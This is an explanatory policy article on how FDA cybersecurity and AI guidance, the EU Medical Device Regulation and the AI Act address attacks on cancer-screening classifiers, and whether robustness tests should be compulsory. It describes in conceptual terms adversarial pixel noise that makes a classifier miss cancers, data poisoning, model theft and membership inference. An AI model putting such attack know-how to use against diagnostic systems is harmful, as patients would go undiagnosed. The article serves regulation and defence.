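The FDA issued the current edition of its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. The word "should" in the guidance means a recommendation, and makers can take another approach that satisfies the law. The recommendations still matter because the FDA can refuse to authorise a device. Makers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the maker couldn't supply adequate data, the agency would probably reject the claim of equivalence.

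The FDA recommends that makers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data crossing it. Mirsky and colleagues gained nearly this level of access in a working hospital. Makers should therefore check cryptographically that incoming data hasn't changed in transit or in storage. The agency warns that such a check doesn't establish that the data is valid. A hash has the same limitation when the original image is false.

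Makers should also check that incoming data is well formed and, where appropriate, that its values are within safe limits. Pixel noise would pass both checks. If an attacker changes every pixel of a mammogram by 0.004, the result is still a valid DICOM file, and every value is still between black and white.

A device maker can't dismiss attacks as rare. The FDA argues that nobody can quantify their likelihood from past incidents or modeling, so a security assessment should consider how easily someone could exploit a weakness. The maker may assume the worst case or justify a milder assessment. A milder assessment would be hard to justify by arguing that attackers can't reach the scans, because the FDA recommends assuming that they already control the network.

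This approach doesn't rely on incident records, which can't establish how often attacks happen, but it also doesn't settle whether a particular defence's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The FDA leaves that partly to a separate safety assessment, and says that measures to control security risks shouldn't create new safety risks, or vice versa. A maker that used adversarial training to improve security would therefore have to account for any additional cancers the classifier missed as a result.

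The FDA also asks makers to explain how their devices would withstand or respond to an attack that could harm many patients at once. For a screening classifier, the obvious example is an intruder altering every scan at a site.

### What the recommended tests would find

The FDA recommends that device makers test each security control, look for known vulnerabilities, and carry out fuzz testing and penetration testing. Fuzz testing feeds malformed or unexpected data to the software to check that it handles them correctly. The FDA uses the word "robustness" in these testing recommendations, where it most likely means that a malformed file shouldn't make the program crash or malfunction.

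Fuzz testing is very unlikely to find an adversarial example, because random changes to an image barely change a classifier's score. A tester could try random changes for years and might not make the classifier miss a given cancer, even if an attacker who can compute the gradient could do it in one step.

Penetration testers try to break into a product as an attacker would. They could attack the classifier, or test only passwords, network connections and software updates. The FDA asks for reports that state the scope, methods and duration of the tests and how independent the testers were, so a reviewer should at least be able to tell whether the testers attacked the classifier.

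One part of the guidance fits machine learning badly. The FDA considers an algorithm change unlikely to affect cybersecurity if it doesn't alter the software's structure or connectivity, and lets the maker submit much less security documentation for it. Retraining a classifier could fall into this category, even though it changes the weights that determine which noise will fool the model and could let poisoned data corrupt it. The FDA says it will still consider known security concerns for any type of change, so a reviewer could ask for more documentation.

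The guidance also largely leaves out patient privacy. The FDA generally doesn't treat the loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on a device's safety or effectiveness, and refers makers to other laws, including HIPAA. Membership inference would therefore fall mainly under those laws.

### The unfinished guidance on AI

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft the FDA issued on 7 January 2025, includes the attacks that the cybersecurity guidance omits. It names data poisoning, model stealing and "model evasion", the FDA's term for attacks that use adversarial examples. It also covers leaks of training data and deliberate attempts to bias a model or make its performance drift.

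Under the draft, makers should explain how their security tests address the risks to the model. The minimum is fuzz testing and penetration testing, so a maker could meet it without running PGD or any other attack that uses the classifier's weights. The draft sets no perturbation budget or pass mark.

For model evasion, the FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks on inputs. It warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy and asks makers to explain how they manage the trade-off. This may be the most useful request in the draft, since a defence can't be judged without knowing how much it reduces accuracy on clean images. For data poisoning, the FDA suggests hashes, checks for anomalies and adversarial training, though the last might do little against a visible trigger.

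The draft also encourages makers to monitor performance after release and to watch for signs of corrupted input data. The FDA generally doesn't require a plan for this monitoring for devices cleared by showing substantial equivalence.

The draft isn't in force. The FDA website still marked it "Not for implementation" in July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list of lower-priority planned guidance. It has issued two editions of its cybersecurity guidance since the draft came out, and the current one still doesn't mention these attacks. But the 2026 revision mainly aligned the text with new quality-management rules, so the omission doesn't mean the agency has changed its mind.

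### What European law requires

In the European Union, software that helps diagnose cancer is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation. Makers must develop it according to the state of the art, accounting for risk management and information security. They must also specify the IT security measures needed to run it, including protection against unauthorised access. These duties are already in force, but the regulation doesn't mention attacks on machine-learning models.

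Article 15 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name model theft, which would presumably count as an attack on confidentiality.

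Article 15 leaves "appropriate" largely undefined. It sets no minimum accuracy under attack and doesn't specify which attacks to test against. It calls for the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so technical standards will probably have to supply the detail.

When a maker seeks approval for diagnostic software, the Medical Device Regulation generally requires an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. AI software that needs this assessment counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The notified body then checks the requirements of both laws together, and the maker can combine the technical documentation.

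The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, delayed these duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A product already on the market by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 15 would not apply to them directly, so the 2028 date may not be final.

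| Text | Status | Altered inputs | Poisoned data | Model theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | Only as data altered in transit or storage | Not named | Not named |
| FDA guidance on AI | Draft, not binding | Named | Named | Named |
| Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Not named | Not named | Not named |
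| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on devices from August 2028, unless amended | Named | Named | Probably covered |

### What a silent summary can show

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises, but a hospital is unlikely to learn from it whether the maker tested its classifier against attack. In its draft, the FDA recommends that summaries describe how the device uses AI, the type of model, the data behind it, the uncertainty of its predictions and any plans for updates. Security testing isn't on the list. Makers also leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a penetration test report could contain both.

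Suppose, using invented figures, that makers test 20% of their classifiers with adversarial examples and mention the testing in the summaries of one in ten of those. Out of 1,000 products, 200 were tested, and 180 of those have summaries that don't mention it. The summaries of the 800 untested products don't mention testing either. The chance that a product was tested if its summary doesn't mention testing is therefore 180 in 980, or about 18%, close to the original 20%.

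If the rules required makers to report such tests and 95% of those that had done them complied, only 10 tested products would have summaries that didn't mention a test. The chance that a product had been tested, given that its summary didn't mention a test, would fall to 10 in 810, or about 1%. Leaving a test out of the summary is evidence that it wasn't done only if a maker that had done it would be expected to mention it.

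A summary that does mention robustness may not help a buyer much either, because it could mean robustness to broken files, blurred images or a single-step attack that the classifier easily resists. To judge the result, the buyer would need to know which attack was used, the perturbation budget, whether the attack took account of any defences, and the accuracy on clean images.

The laboratory experiments described earlier can't fill this gap, because they tested attacks on research models, not authorised products. The AI Act should eventually help European buyers, because it requires a high-risk system's instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the maker has tested.

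### Whether to make robustness tests compulsory

One argument for compulsory tests is that hospitals replace software slowly, which makes it more valuable to find weaknesses before a product goes on sale. Finlayson and colleagues documented this slow replacement in their 2018 preprint, though they didn't propose a mandatory test. The FDA similarly says of security in general that problems can be harder to fix once a device is on the market, and that a weakness a penetration tester can exploit will probably become easier for attackers to exploit over the device's life.

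Hospitals usually can't test a commercial model thoroughly themselves because they have no access to its parameters. They can run only black-box attacks, and a model that resists those might still fail against a white-box attack. The FDA argues that users need security information from the maker to manage a device's risks. This argument supports disclosure, but it supports compulsory testing only if makers wouldn't otherwise have results to disclose. The European Union goes further and legally requires resistance to attack, although it hasn't said how makers should measure it.

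Critics can point out that there is no agreed threat model, meaning a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism of research papers applies at least as strongly to a legal test, which could require makers to resist pixel noise when real attackers would tamper with the image's content instead.

A pass mark would also be hard to choose. The adversarially trained network for kidney cancer slides would pass or fail depending on the perturbation budget, even if the noise were always too faint for most people to notice. A demanding pass mark could also lead makers to choose defences that miss more cancers when nobody is attacking.

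Industry's main concern is delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, a letter to the FDA dated 19 October 2026, warned that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, among others, and was commenting on generative AI, not on robustness tests for cancer classifiers. It was responding to an FDA discussion paper. That paper sets no regulatory expectations, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but it suggests scrutinising devices according to their clinical significance and how independently they act. On that basis, software that replaced a mammogram reader would face more scrutiny than software that only marked lesions. There is no consensus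 yet. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

By the earlier screening figures, holding software back for three months could mean about 50 to 375 more missed cancers in a programme that screens a million women a year.

Testing a classifier against attacks needn't take long, because the maker already has the model's parameters and computing an attack can take only minutes, as it did for the universal noise pattern on tissue slides. Most of the delay would come from retraining and revalidating a classifier that failed. A rule requiring makers to run a standard set of attacks and publish the results, without a pass mark, would avoid much of that delay. It would still need agreement on which attacks to include, and a poor choice could reassure buyers about a classifier that a stronger attack would defeat.
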